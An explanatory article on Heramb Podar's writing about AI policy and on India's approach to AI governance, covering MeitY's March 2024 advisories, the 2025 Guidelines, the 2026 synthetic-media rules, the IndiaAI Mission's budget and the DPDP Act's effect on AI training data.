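# Heramb Podar's writing on India's national approach to AI governance

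## Who Heramb Podar is and how India makes AI policy

Heramb Podar is an Indian writer on AI policy. He posts on the Effective Altruism Forum (EA Forum), a discussion site for a movement whose members use evidence and argument to find ways to do the most good. Many of them rank advanced AI among the most serious risks to humanity. Podar is mainly interested in how countries outside the United States and the European Union govern AI. India is the most populous of those countries. For years, its central government steered AI companies through strategies, spending programmes and ministry notices, while Parliament passed no law specifically on AI.

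### Podar's roles and writings

Erevna's *Heramb Podar*, an early biography on a Harvard University website, is undated, but the file name of its photograph suggests March 2023. Podar was then a senior at the Indian Institute of Technology Roorkee, a public engineering university in northern India, and co-executive director of a group called Policy for the People. He had interned at the Millennium Project, a think tank that studies the future, and written a book on cryptocurrency policy in India.

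By October 2024 he was writing for the Indian chapter of Encode Justice (now Encode). Semafor's *What Gen Z wants from AI policymakers* reports that Sneha Revanur founded the organisation at 15 to mobilise high school and college students around AI. On his EA Forum profile, also undated, Podar lists himself as an AI policy research fellow at the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a non-profit in Washington, and a student at IIT Roorkee. The fellowship probably falls around late 2024, because he shared the *CAIDP Statement on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* on the forum on 30 November that year (Podar, 2024). He also lists AI policy around the world "apart from the US, EU" among the things he can help people with. His dated posts stop in July 2025, so any of these roles may have changed since.

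His longest work on governance is *Bridging the International AI Governance Divide* (Podar, Baffour and colleagues, 2025), an Encode report from January 2025, written for the AI summit in France that February. In it, Podar and his colleagues ask the governments of the Global North, broadly the rich countries, to bring the Global South into international work on AI safety. Podar is the primary author among eleven, and the contributors come from eight Global South countries and the United States.

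Much of their case appeals to self-interest. If some countries regulate weakly, companies can move risky practices there, as exporters of toxic waste did in the 1980s and 1990s until governments agreed on the Basel Convention. The harm also reaches other countries, as it did in 2008, when melamine-tainted milk from China led 24 countries to impose bans. They argue that fewer governments will comply with a treaty if most of the world had no part in writing it, because it will look like a Western imposition. Their recommendations cover safety institutes in the Global South, a moratorium on lethal autonomous weapons, the use of AI for development, human rights assessments, and language and cultural bias in AI models.

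In a footnote, Podar and his co-authors say the report leaves out what Global South governments should do themselves, and they promise a second report on that question. That report would be the natural place for his advice to the Indian government, but it is not among his known publications.

Podar's work on autonomous weapons is a joint project with Alycia Colijn of Encode Justice Netherlands. *Policy Brief* (Colijn and Podar, 2024), the first version, appeared on Encode's website on 15 October 2024. The full white paper, *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Podar and Colijn, 2025), followed in February 2025. Podar and Colijn were responding to a draft text from a United Nations expert group on such weapons. The summary on the forum LessWrong, *Technical Risks of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, mainly claims that these weapons work only if software classifies people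 and objects correctly, and that classifiers fail in ways that testing does not reliably reveal. The summary does not discuss India.

Podar comes closest to a view on national policy in a short post of 2 July 2025, *Why Engaging with Global Majority AI Policy Matters* (Podar, 2025). He calls domestic AI rules in the Global Majority (roughly the same countries as the Global South) a final line of defence, since governments may dilute or reverse global agreements. Because few people work on such policy, he adds, a small intervention can shift a country's course. He wants rules that fit local risks, including state surveillance and fragile institutions, rather than copies of European or American law. He names Brazil, South Africa and Indonesia as possible leaders, but not India.

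Little of Podar's known writing is about India's own policy. There is no known full post or paper by him on the ministry's advisory of March 2024, the IndiaAI Mission (the central government's AI spending programme) or the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, and the one work on Indian policy that his biography credits to him is about cryptocurrency. There are a handful of papers and posts on international governance and weapons, plus several dozen forum comments. The comments are brief, often replies to other people, and some read like thinking aloud. They are decent evidence of how he judges policy work but weak evidence of his views on any particular Indian measure, which a reader has to infer.

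### His standards for policy advice

In one comment, Podar says recommendations should build on the status quo or move it. His example of failure is a "National Youth Council" with no mandate. Policymakers who had ignored a youth organisation would now ignore a council of them, while the person who proposed it would believe the job was done. On this view, the empty proposal itself does some harm, because it uses up the energy of the one person who was pushing for change.

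He is equally critical of policy research that sets out to persuade. Podar writes that policy research exists to inform the people who have a stake in a decision, but that much of it seems "written with an agenda in mind to shape the narrative". He expects this to polarise some topics and reduce the legitimacy of the whole field, including researchers who did nothing wrong. He compares this to non-profits whose well-meant actions erode trust in their sector, and mentions the unilateralist's curse. This problem arises when any member of a group can act alone, so the member most optimistic about an action takes it even if most of the others think it harmful.

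Podar's third demand is for clearer definitions. When governments agree to build "safe, trustworthy, and human-centric AI", he calls it "an open call for a DIY definitions", because each regulator will define the words for itself. He wants civil society groups to know what they mean by "explainable" or "algorithmic transparency" before they ask for it. He warns that if people who care about safety leave the technical questions open, somebody else will answer them in a way that makes the concern disappear. He presses for similar detail in other comments, asking what would follow a proposed pause in AI development or an audit of an AI model.

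His own report for Encode meets these standards only in part. Podar and colleagues set a deadline for every objective, such as a feasibility study on safety institutes within six months, which is more than a council without a mandate would offer. But they also propose a working group on development projects and a task force on human rights assessments without naming a body that would have to act on their findings. The report also has an agenda, since its preface is a "collective call to action" from youth advocates. Podar may find this acceptable because the agenda is declared on the first page, but the comment does not distinguish between declared and undeclared agendas.

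### Who makes AI policy in India

The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) is the main ministry for AI policy in India. The *India AI Regulatory Tracker* (2026), compiled by the Indian law firm AZB & Partners, calls it the "nodal" ministry for information technology, which means that it forms national policy in the field and runs the programmes that carry it out. It drafts the rules for online services, sends notices to companies and manages the IndiaAI Mission. MeitY shares responsibility for AI with other bodies, and the tracker has separate chapters on the competition authority, the securities regulator, the central bank and the national computer emergency team. A bank that uses AI to decide on loans therefore has to watch the central bank at least as closely as MeitY.

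NITI Aayog is the central government's policy think tank, which replaced the Planning Commission in 2015. The prime minister chairs it, so its papers carry political weight, but it cannot make law or issue binding orders. Its 2018 National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence presented AI mainly as a means of development, by filling gaps in education, health care and agriculture where institutions fail to reach people, and by improving cities and transport (National Bureau of Asian Research, 2025). MeitY set up four committees, which reported in 2019 on data, national missions, skills, and safety and ethics.

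With so many bodies involved, coordination has been poor. AI Now Institute's *Analyzing India's AI Industrial Policy* calls the approach more reactive than strategic, with several agencies putting out different kinds of policy. In April 2026 the government tried to fix this by creating the AI Governance and Economic Group, a high-level body that brings ministries together with support from an expert committee, according to *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, a column from IAPP, the international association of privacy professionals. The column also reports that ministries sent in about 762 suggestions on where and how to apply AI after India hosted an AI summit in 2026. The suggestions were mostly about adoption and hardly about regulation.

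### Acts, rules and advisories

Indian authorities can address a technology company in three main ways, and the legal force of each is very different.

An act is a law that both houses of Parliament have passed and the president has assented to. It can create new offences, fines and regulators. The main act for online services is the Information Technology Act of 2000 (the IT Act), which is older than social media and has no provisions specific to AI.

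A rule is secondary legislation that a ministry writes under a power granted by an act. The ministry publishes the rule in the official gazette and lays it before Parliament, which can change or annul it. Companies must obey rules as they do acts, but a court can strike down a rule that goes further than its parent act permits. MeitY made the Intermediary Rules of 2021 under the IT Act, and the government later amended them to make platforms label AI-generated content. Sinha notes in *India's New AI Governance Plan Is Much Ado About Nothing* that deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) were until then the only AI problem the government had singled out for regulation.

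An advisory is a notice in which a ministry tells companies how it expects them to meet their existing legal duties. The ministry can issue one without a vote or publication in the gazette, and can withdraw it just as quickly. An advisory has no penalties of its own, so a company that ignores one breaks the law only if it also breaches the underlying act or rule.

Ignoring an advisory can still have consequences because of how the IT Act treats intermediaries, which are services that handle electronic records on behalf of others. Khaitan & Co's *MeitY Advisory Kickstarts a New Regime for AI in India* lists telecom companies, cloud hosts and online marketplaces as typical intermediaries. Social networks and search engines are intermediaries too. The law firm also points out that the IT Act does not define "platform", a word MeitY used when it addressed AI companies.

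Section 79 of the IT Act gives intermediaries safe harbour, which means they are not liable for what their users post or send. Broadly, to qualify, an intermediary must not start the transmission, choose who receives it, or select or alter its contents. It must also exercise the due diligence set out in the 2021 Rules and promptly remove unlawful material after a court order or government notice. An intermediary that fails to meet these conditions loses the protection, but a claimant or prosecutor must still show that the content broke another law and that the company is answerable for it. Even so, having to fight those cases one by one is a serious threat to a service with hundreds of millions of users.

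An advisory gets its practical force from this arrangement. Tripathy (2024) explains in *Analysis* that both notices MeitY sent in March 2024 concerned the position of intermediaries under the IT Act and the 2021 Rules. When the ministry says what it thinks due diligence includes, it also hints at when it will argue that a company has lost safe harbour. A court might disagree with the ministry, but few companies want to risk testing that.

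Generative AI fits this scheme badly. A social network passes on what its users write, but a chatbot writes its own answers, so it is hard to argue that it does not select what they contain. If a chatbot's developer is not an intermediary, safe harbour never protected it, and a threat to remove that protection has no force. If the developer is an intermediary, the conditions in Section 79 look almost impossible to meet. The IT Act does not settle whether the developer is an intermediary, because its drafters did not have chatbots in mind.

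### Why there was no AI law

When Podar began writing on AI policy, around 2023, India's lack of an AI law was deliberate. In April 2023 the government told Parliament that it was not considering a law to regulate the growth of AI. But at about the same time, MeitY published a blueprint for a Digital India Act, a planned successor to the IT Act, that mentioned regulating "high-risk AI systems". Mohanty and Sahu (2024) discuss both signals in *India's Advance on AI Regulation*, written for Carnegie India. They write that the approach was fragmented because people inside the government held several different views and none had prevailed.

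EastMojo's *Why India can afford to wait and watch before regulating AI* (August 2023) also made a reasonable case for waiting. The European Union was still negotiating its AI Act, which sets stricter duties for riskier uses, and India could see how such schemes worked before choosing one. Waiting does little damage if the harms in the meantime are small and existing law can deal with them. The wait also had a natural end, because the European act entered into force in August 2024. Podar's later post on the Global Majority, if applied to India, gives a reason against long delay, since national rules can't serve as a last line of defence if they are still under study when the global agreements weaken.

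The economic motive was probably stronger than either of these. The 2018 strategy had treated AI as a tool for growth and public services, and officials did not want to burden an industry they hoped to build. Jain and Tiwari, who favour a comprehensive statute, describe the old policy in *India's AI Reckoning* (2026) as case-by-case regulation that relied on the industry to regulate itself. By the time they wrote, in August 2026, the government had begun to accept that AI needed regulation. In early 2024 it was still working with a statute from 2000, a set of rules from 2021 and a blueprint that had not become a bill. It first issued an advisory telling companies to get its permission before they deployed certain AI models in India.

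## The March 2024 advisory on AI models and what followed it

The permission requirement came in MeitY's second notice about AI-generated content in little over two months. In the first, which was about deepfakes, MeitY told all intermediaries to bring their terms of use fully into line with Rule 3(1)(b) of the 2021 Rules, which lists the content that users may not post, including misinformation and impersonation. The ministry almost certainly sent that notice on 26 December 2023, the date given in its own letter of 1 March, *Due diligence by Intermediaries / Platforms under the Information Technology Act, 2000* (2024), and in a government answer to the Rajya Sabha (2024), the upper house of Parliament. JSA's *Revised MeitY Advisory on deployment of AI models*, a law firm's briefing, gives 23 December.

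### The Gemini dispute and the 1 March text

In February 2024 a journalist asked Gemini, Google's chatbot, whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. Gemini answered that some experts had described his policies that way. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then the junior minister at MeitY, publicly accused Google of breaking the IT Rules. Google replied that Gemini was not always reliable on political topics, and Chandrasekhar said that being unreliable did not exempt a company from the law. The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, links the March advisory to this dispute and to the approaching national elections. The exchange probably also explains why MeitY used the loose term "unreliable" to describe a class of software.

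MeitY sent the letter on Friday 1 March without publishing it. Companies now needed the "explicit permission of the Government of India" to offer an "under-testing / unreliable" AI model to users on the "Indian Internet". They also had to label the model's output as possibly wrong, and could use a "consent popup" to tell users so.

Companies also had to make sure that their AI did not let users share unlawful content, did not "permit any bias or discrimination" and did not threaten the integrity of elections. If a tool could produce text, audio or video that might serve as misinformation, its output needed a permanent label or identifier showing its origin. MeitY asked all intermediaries to comply immediately and to send a status report within 15 days.

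### Why companies and lawyers objected

The advisory had little legal basis. MeitY tied the demand about unlawful content to Rule 3(1)(b), but cited no provision for the permission requirement, and neither the IT Act nor the 2021 Rules gives the ministry power to license AI models. The wording was also inconsistent. Companies "must" have permission, yet the ministry "advised" and "requested" them to comply, and then warned of prosecution for breaches of the Act and the Rules. Lifeboat Foundation's *India reverses AI stance, requires government approval for model launches*, which reposts a TechCrunch report, says the ministry admitted that the advisory was not legally binding. In the same report, Chandrasekhar calls the advisory a signal that "this is the future of regulation". A company could therefore ignore it without breaking any law, but the ministry also interprets the safe harbour conditions.

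Companies also could not tell which models needed permission. Every large language model sometimes produces false statements, so on a literal reading all of them are unreliable and need approval. On a narrow reading, the requirement covers only models that their developers still describe as experimental. The letter has no definition that would settle this. IAPP's *India's foray into regulating AI* criticises the lack of uniform definitions for "untested", "significant" and "Indian Internet". "Indian Internet" could mean services hosted in India, services aimed at Indian users or any website that an Indian can open. The word "significant" does not appear in the 1 March letter. Chandrasekhar used it afterwards, when he explained which companies the ministry had in mind. The 2021 Rules have a category of "significant social media intermediary", based on the number of users, but MeitY did not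 refer to it.

After start-ups protested, Chandrasekhar wrote on X that the advisory was aimed at large technology firms and did not apply to start-ups, which made its scope less clear. AI Spectrum India's *India's MeitY advisory on AI sparks industry debate* points out that nothing in the advisory supported this. Hasgeek's *AI ecosystem feedback on MeitY's Advisory* summarises responses from start-ups and developers, including a complaint that nobody knew whether a minister's posts were legally binding. The contributors asked for a later deadline, an official clarification and a public consultation before MeitY enforced anything.

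The burden of seeking approval would have fallen mostly on small companies. A company like Google has lawyers in Delhi and can delay a product for some months, but a start-up with a year's money in the bank can't easily wait for permission from an office that has not announced how to apply, what tests a model must pass or how long a decision will take. Approval would also have been awkward for the government, because officials would have faced questions whenever a model they had cleared gave an embarrassing answer.

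Podar is not known to have analysed the advisory, but some of his forum comments are relevant to it. He passes on a remark that policy people thrive in moments of regulatory uncertainty, while companies suffer from it. He also doubts that anyone has a good answer to what should happen after an audit finds something wrong with a model, since researchers cannot yet isolate the mechanism behind a given behaviour. It seems fairly safe to infer that he would ask the same question about a permission scheme with no published test. He would probably have more sympathy with the advisory's aim, because he worries about people relying too heavily on AI that is merely good enough, and a plain warning about errors is a simple response to that.

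### The 15 March replacement

MeitY replaced the advisory on 15 March, a day before the status reports were due. The new text dropped the permission requirement and the reports. According to Inc42's *IT Ministry removes approval need for new AI models rollout*, companies could now offer under-tested or unreliable models to "users in India" if they labelled the output as possibly unreliable. "Users in India" is clearer than the earlier advisory's "Indian Internet". The ministry also widened the clause to include "further development on such models", so a company that adapts somebody else's model has to warn its users too.

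Much of the rest of the advisory survived the revision. Udayavani, an Indian newspaper, quotes the revised clause on synthetic text, audio and video, which opens in the same words as the old one. Saraf and Partners' *Advisory on AI usage by platforms and intermediaries* lists the ban on "any bias or discrimination" among the requirements of the new text. No company can comply with that ban if it is taken literally, because models pick up biases from the human writing they learn from, and developers can reduce those biases but cannot show that none remain. MeitY also left "unreliable" undefined. It removed the demand that would have stopped products from launching but kept most of the vague language, perhaps because such language puts little burden on companies when nobody enforces it.

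Some observers gave the government credit for the reversal. Nachiappan (2024), in *India's Nimble AI Approach*, treats the issue and withdrawal of the advisory as evidence of nimble policy. This view has some merit. MeitY heard the objections and acted on the main one in two weeks, whereas a mistake in a statute can take years to repair. Governments that regulate a fast-moving technology will make mistakes, and it helps if they can reverse them.

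But the lack of procedure that let MeitY withdraw the advisory quickly had also let it issue the advisory without consulting anyone. Within days, Sinha (2024), in *The Many Questions About India's New AI Advisory*, called it a "rushed foray into AI regulation". A two-week consultation on a draft would have raised the same objections without frightening anyone. Instead, as Mohanty and Sahu of Carnegie India write, the advisory came after a lull of nearly a year and jolted the industry. On balance, the episode looks more like a drafting failure that MeitY corrected quickly than a method worth repeating.

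### Existing law first: the 2025 Guidelines and the 2026 rules

MeitY took more care with its next major document, the India AI Governance Guidelines, circulating a draft report in January 2025 before releasing the final version on 5 November. AZB & Partners' *MeitY releases Guidelines on AI Governance* (2025) describes the final version as combining new institutions, voluntary measures and "techno-legal" instruments, which are technical tools that help companies comply with the law. The Guidelines set out seven principles, or sutras, one of which is to favour innovation over restraint, and propose a national database of AI incidents.

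In the Guidelines, MeitY concluded that India did not need a separate AI law at that stage because existing statutes already cover many of the harms. Fraud is a crime whether or not the fraudster used a voice-cloning tool, and consumer law applies to a defective service that runs on AI. The ministry acknowledged gaps, including the old question of whether "intermediary" fits a system that generates its own content. The argument for relying on existing law is reasonable for harms with a clear victim and an identifiable culprit. It is weaker for prevention, because courts deal with injuries after they happen, and no existing law requires developers to test general-purpose models before release.

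In his November 2025 article, Sinha objected that the framework relied largely on industry to regulate itself. S Krishnan, the ministry's top civil servant, presented the restraint as deliberate, saying the government was not leading with regulation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) classes the Guidelines as non-binding and finds that India has no AI regulator or AI-specific powers.

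In February 2026 the government amended the 2021 Rules, turning the part of the March 2024 advisory that dealt with deepfakes into binding law. The amendments define synthetically generated information as authentic-looking audio, images or video that AI has created or altered. They exclude routine editing, accessibility improvements and good-faith educational or design work. Services that let users make such content must label it. Platforms such as X and Instagram must also take it down within three hours once a court or competent authority flags it, according to The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026). The government has since proposed that the label stay visible for as long as the content is on screen.

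The change in legal form matters more than the change in content, because a platform that ignores the amended rules directly risks losing its safe harbour. Their definition is narrower than the advisory's, though, because it leaves out text.

### A start-up with a new chatbot

A hypothetical ten-person company in Bengaluru has adapted a freely available language model to answer farmers' questions about crop loans. The chatbot produces only text. The founders have tested it on a few hundred questions and know that it sometimes gets interest rates wrong.

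| | 1 March 2024 text | 15 March 2024 text | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government permission | Yes, if the model is "under-testing / unreliable" | No | No |
| Warning that answers may be wrong | Yes | Yes | Yes, under the 15 March advisory |
| Label or identifier on AI-made content | Yes, including text that could serve as misinformation | Yes, including text | Binding for realistic audio, images and video; advisory only for text |
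| Status report to MeitY | Yes, within 15 days | No | No |
| Legal force | Advisory | Advisory | Advisory, plus binding rules on synthetic media |

Under the 1 March text, the founders must first work out whether they run an "intermediary or platform". A cautious lawyer would assume that they do. Since they know about the errors, they can hardly call the chatbot reliable, so they should ask for permission and wait. They could rely on Chandrasekhar's post on X instead, but they would then have only a social media post to set against an official letter that mentions prosecution. The identifier is also a technical problem. A developer can embed data in an image file, but a farmer who copies two sentences of advice into a text message loses any data attached to them.

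Two weeks later the founders can launch at once, as long as they warn users that the answers may be wrong. They must also explain in their terms of service what happens to people who misuse the chatbot. They can't avoid the warning by arguing that another company built the underlying model, because the revised clause covers further development.

In December 2026 the text chatbot has much the same duties, because the February rules do not cover it and MeitY has not visibly withdrawn the 15 March advisory. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, from October 2026, still lists the March 2024 advisories among India's AI governance instruments. If the founders add a feature that makes realistic video messages from a loan officer, they have to label the videos. If they also host the videos, somebody has to be on call at night to meet the three-hour limit, which is a real burden for ten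 people. A separate statute covers the farmers' personal data.

The most likely harm in this example is that a farmer takes a bad loan because the chatbot gave the wrong interest rate. No binding AI rule covers this. The farmer might have a claim under consumer law, and the central bank might act if a lender runs the chatbot, but nobody has to check the chatbot's accuracy before launch. Podar has complained that policy writers write with generative AI in mind and miss risks in other fields, such as robotics. India's binding rules are even narrower, covering only generative AI that makes realistic media.

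### From coordination to talk of a law

The AI Governance and Economic Group of April 2026 grew out of a body proposed in the Guidelines. It coordinates ministries, studies the effect of AI on jobs, and sorts uses of AI into those to "deploy", "pilot" and "defer". MeitY's secretary chairs its expert committee. IAPP notes that the group leaves out the central bank, the competition authority, the securities and telecom regulators and the Data Protection Board. The omission is odd for a body meant to fix poor coordination, because these regulators have some of the strongest enforcement powers over companies that use AI.

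The group soon turned to legislation. In late April, Aryan (2026) reported in *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* that the group would push for a single legal framework for AI companies, including developers of language models and chatbots. Such a framework could resolve the Bengaluru founders' first question, because their duties would depend on what they build rather than on whether they count as an intermediary.

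Ministers and officials also became more open to a new law over the summer. In June, Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister in charge of MeitY, said that the IT Act predated the rapid rise of AI and that India might need a new framework. On 3 July Krishnan said that existing law had been adequate for early concerns such as deepfakes, but that "probably the time has come to look at a separate legislation". The Pioneer also reports that he said officials could draft a bill, but that he would not predict when it would come out. The ministry had decided against a new law eight months earlier.

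There is less agreement on what the law should contain. Pattanaik (2026), in *From Guidelines to Law*, argues that its contents matter more than whether it passes. He wants India to borrow the European Union's risk-based design, learn from Europe's mistakes and hold the state to the same standard as business. Podar, who is concerned about government surveillance, would probably agree about the state but be warier of borrowing from Europe. On 8 October, Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within a month that would focus instead on safety and deepfakes. Prokerala's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026) quotes his call for "a techno-legal solution" and reports his view that industry must take primary responsibility for the risks. His comments leave open how much a law would require of developers beyond what they already do voluntarily.

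Later that month Vaishnaw went further and said that the risks of AI now warranted a law, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026). On 6 December, four weeks after the consultation paper was due, Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported that the ministry attributed the delay to advances in AI models. If officials are rewriting the paper to account for the most capable models, the eventual law could cover much more than deepfakes.

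## Public money and personal data: the IndiaAI Mission and the data protection law

While MeitY works on its overdue consultation paper, the government already shapes AI through the IndiaAI Mission and a general data law, the Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 (DPDP Act). Podar discusses neither in his known writing, though a few of his remarks on computing power and human rights are relevant.

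### What the Mission pays for

The cabinet approved the Mission on 7 March 2024, six days after MeitY told companies to seek permission for unreliable models. The outlay is Rs 10,371.92 crore over five years, about $1.25 billion at the time (a crore is ten million). MeitY's *Progress of IndiaAI Mission* (2024), an answer to a question in the Rajya Sabha, gives the planned split.

| Part | What it pays for | Rs crore | Share |
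|---|---|---|---|
| Compute Capacity | Subsidised access to AI chips | 4,563.36 | 44.0% |
| Innovation Centre | Large models built in India | 1,971.37 | 19.0% |
| Startup Financing | Funding for AI start-ups | 1,942.50 | 18.7% |
| FutureSkills | Fellowships, and data labs in smaller cities | 882.94 | 8.5% |
| Application Development | Tools for health care, farming and other public needs | 689.05 | 6.6% |
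| Datasets Platform | Public sector data in a form that suits AI | 199.55 | 1.9% |
| Overheads and contingency | Administration | 102.69 | 1.0% |
| Safe & Trusted AI | Tools and guidelines for responsible AI | 20.46 | 0.2% |

The IndiaAI Mission budgets 223 times as much for computing power as for safety, and five times as much for overheads as for safety. The comparison is a little unfair, because chips cost far more than researchers. Still, the safety budget is about $2.5 million over five years, too little to fund a large research group.

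By December 2024 MeitY had selected eight safety projects, mostly on bias, privacy and explaining how models reach their answers. Podar's university, IIT Roorkee, has one on reducing bias in datasets. Track-LLM, a framework for assessing the transparency and risks of language models, comes closest to general model safety. Another is a toolkit for auditing algorithms. The IndiaAI Safety Institute, announced a month later, also belongs to this part of the Mission.

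### How the chips reach users

The original target was 10,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run most AI models. Private cloud companies, not the government, own most of the chips and bid for a place on an approved list, according to veda.ng, a website that has traced the Mission's accounts. IndiaAI, the MeitY body that runs the Mission, then approves users and pays part of their bill. Start-ups, small businesses, researchers, students and government bodies are eligible.

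The commonly quoted price of Rs 65 an hour, which ISPP's *India's AI Push* (2026) gives for more than 38,000 GPUs, applies only to some entry-level chips, according to veda.ng. In a May 2025 tender, the lowest bids for Nvidia's H100, a chip suited to training large models, were Rs 134 to Rs 153 an hour.

The subsidy is normally 40%. According to Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups*, teams that build foundation models (large general-purpose models that others can adapt) get their computing free. But in the best-documented deal, press reports say Sarvam AI, a Bengaluru start-up, received only 40%, or Rs 98.68 crore of a Rs 246.71 crore bill for 4,096 H100s over six months. The subsidy was reportedly debt that converts into shares, and it may leave the government with 1% to 2% of the company. Perhaps the 100% subsidy came later or goes only to some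 teams.

### Sovereign models and results so far

Sarvam was the first company selected to build a "sovereign" model, one that an Indian team develops and controls so that the country depends less on foreign suppliers. Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026) also lists BharatGen, Soket AI, Gnani.ai, Gan.ai, Avataar AI and Zenteq among the recipients of computing subsidies. According to *India develops well calibrated AI law framework*, their projects include Sarvam's language models, the larger of which has 105 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), Gnani's speech model and Avataar's video generator. Takshashila describes the models as multilingual interfaces between citizens and public services, and says that the most advanced reasoning still comes from American and Chinese labs.

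The news agency ANI reported in *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026) that by August 2026 the government had selected 20 model proposals and approved subsidised computing for 237 projects. It also counted 62 prototypes and 20 deployed applications. The 237 projects were approved for about 9.3 million GPU hours, enough to run 38,000 chips continuously for about ten days. That total probably leaves out the big model builders, because Sarvam's reported allocation alone would come to nearly 18 million hours.

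IndiaAI has received its funding slowly. By 9 February 2026, nearly two years into the five-year Mission, it had received Rs 400.94 crore, or 3.9% of the outlay. The government cut the Mission's 2025–26 budget from Rs 2,000 crore to Rs 800 crore and set aside Rs 1,000 crore for the following year. Even if IndiaAI spends all of that, it will have spent less than a fifth of the outlay by March 2027. Takshashila Institution puts the computing subsidies already paid at over Rs 1,100 crore, but this is nearly three times what IndiaAI had received. The figure may include money promised but not yet paid, or it may be a mistake for the Rs 111.85 crore that Outlook Business reports.

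Many of the chips also seem to be idle. According to an Economic Times report on a letter from IndiaAI to its suppliers, relayed by veda.ng, suppliers had committed 33,099 GPUs, IndiaAI had assigned 12,638 of them, and users were running 7,418. In October 2026, Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* reported that suppliers might look for customers abroad, which would make sense if Indian demand were falling short. In *At this point, we need an 80k page*, a thread of short posts on the EA Forum, Podar complains that too many people in policy confuse "movement with progress". He was writing about draft bills, but the complaint also fits the IndiaAI Mission, which advertises how many chips are available but rarely how many are in use.

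In *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, Sahdev (2026) argues that the Mission should spend less on computing and more on data. He writes that computing gets cheaper every year without India's help, whereas collecting text and speech in India's many languages takes deliberate effort. The idle chips support his argument, since they suggest that most applicants are not held back by a shortage of hardware. His argument is weaker for a team like Sarvam, which can't postpone training for three years until prices fall. More money for data would also raise privacy questions. The Mission's AIKosh platform hosts over 7,500 datasets, and veda.ng notes a complaint that MeitY has not published a procedure for removing details that could identify people.

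### What the DPDP Act requires

Parliament passed the DPDP Act in August 2023, six years after the Supreme Court held in the Puttaswamy case that privacy is a fundamental right. Podar calls keeping human rights at the centre of AI policy discussions "extremely underappreciated", because respect for them is already an established norm. The Act is a good Indian example, because a right that judges recognised led to a statute with fines, while India's AI principles remain voluntary.

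The DPDP Act covers digital data about identifiable people. An organisation that decides why and how to process such data needs the person's consent or another ground from a short list, such as medical emergencies and state benefits. Consent must be free, specific, informed and unambiguous, and people can withdraw it. European law also lets a company process data without consent where its "legitimate interests" outweigh the person's, and AI developers often rely on this for training. The Act has no equivalent, so consent matters more in India.

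On the other hand, the Act does not apply to personal data that people have made public themselves, or that someone else has published under a legal duty. European law has no such general exclusion, so India is much more permissive in this respect.

Research, archiving and statistics are also exempt if nobody uses the data to make decisions about a particular person and the work meets standards in the 2025 Rules. The Act does not define research, so a company training a commercial model could try to claim the exemption. But a reading that broad would undo much of the Act, and a careful lawyer would not rely on it.

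The central government can exempt any state body it names from the data protection law, on grounds such as national security and public order. Podar wants national AI rules to deal with state surveillance, so he would probably see this exemption as a serious weakness. The government can also exempt certain start-ups from some of the law's duties.

The central government appoints the members of the Data Protection Board, which investigates breaches and imposes fines but cannot write rules. Companies can appeal to the existing telecom tribunal. The largest fine, Rs 250 crore, is for failing to protect data properly. Training a model on personal data without a valid ground falls into a residual category, where the maximum fine is Rs 50 crore. The fines go to the government, and the Act gives victims no compensation.

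Most of these duties are not yet binding. The provisions on the Board took effect when MeitY issued the Rules in November 2025. The Rules schedule the registration of consent managers, services through which people give and withdraw consent, for one year later. The main duties start in May 2027, when the Act will be fully in force (Kazia and Kittane, 2026, *Building AI strategies according to India's new data framework*). Companies have repeatedly hoped for a delay, but IAPP reports that Krishnan, MeitY's secretary, ruled one out in August 2026.

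### A developer scrapes the Indian web

Suppose a company in Hyderabad copies several million Indian web pages in June 2027 to train a language model. According to JSA's *Digital Personal Data Protection Act* (2024), anyone who processes personal data in India to train a model must comply with the Act. Whether the Act covers particular data depends largely on who published it.

| What the company copies | Does the Act cover it? | Why |
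|---|---|---|
| A table of rainfall by district | No | It has no personal data |
| A woman's public blog post about her own illness | No | She published it herself |
| A passage in the same post about her brother's illness | Yes, unless he had made it public | She cannot waive the Act for him |
| An election candidate's statement of assets on an official site | No | The law requires its publication |
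| A news report that names a robbery suspect | Probably yes | The newspaper had no legal duty to publish the name |
| A leaked list of a shop's customers | Yes | Neither the customers nor the law made it public |

The blog post is the hardest case for the company, because one page mixes exempt and covered data. Software that copies millions of pages can't reliably tell whether a person named on a page put the information there, and the company can't get consent from everyone it finds. It could filter out names and phone numbers, buy data from people who have obtained consent, or risk a fine. The exclusion also doesn't specify whether the woman's data stays exempt if she later deletes her post.

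A company that scrapes the same pages from abroad falls under the Act only if the processing is connected with offering goods or services to people in India. The developer of a foreign chatbot with users in India seems to meet that test, though it could argue that training the model and selling the chatbot are separate activities.

Customers who agreed to let the Hyderabad company train on their conversations can also withdraw consent later, and the company then generally has to erase their data. It can easily delete a conversation from a dataset, but removing the conversation's influence from a finished model is much harder, short of retraining. The Act does not settle whether a model that has memorised personal data counts as holding it. One of the Mission's eight safety projects, at IIT Jodhpur, is on "machine unlearning", the attempt to remove the influence of particular data from a trained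 model.

### Whether this amounts to AI governance

The government argues that the money and the safeguards work together. NeGD, the National e-Governance Division, says that the Mission combines computing power and open datasets with guardrails such as consent, security and redress. This argument has some merit, because the government influences which languages and uses Indian models serve when it chooses which teams get cheap chips, and the DPDP Act puts legal limits on the data those models learn from. Mondaq's *AI Regulation in India* describes the country's mix of existing laws, guidance and sector rules as an emerging "layered framework" rather than a regulatory vacuum. The DPDP Act is one of the stronger layers because, unlike the 2025 Guidelines, it comes with fines.

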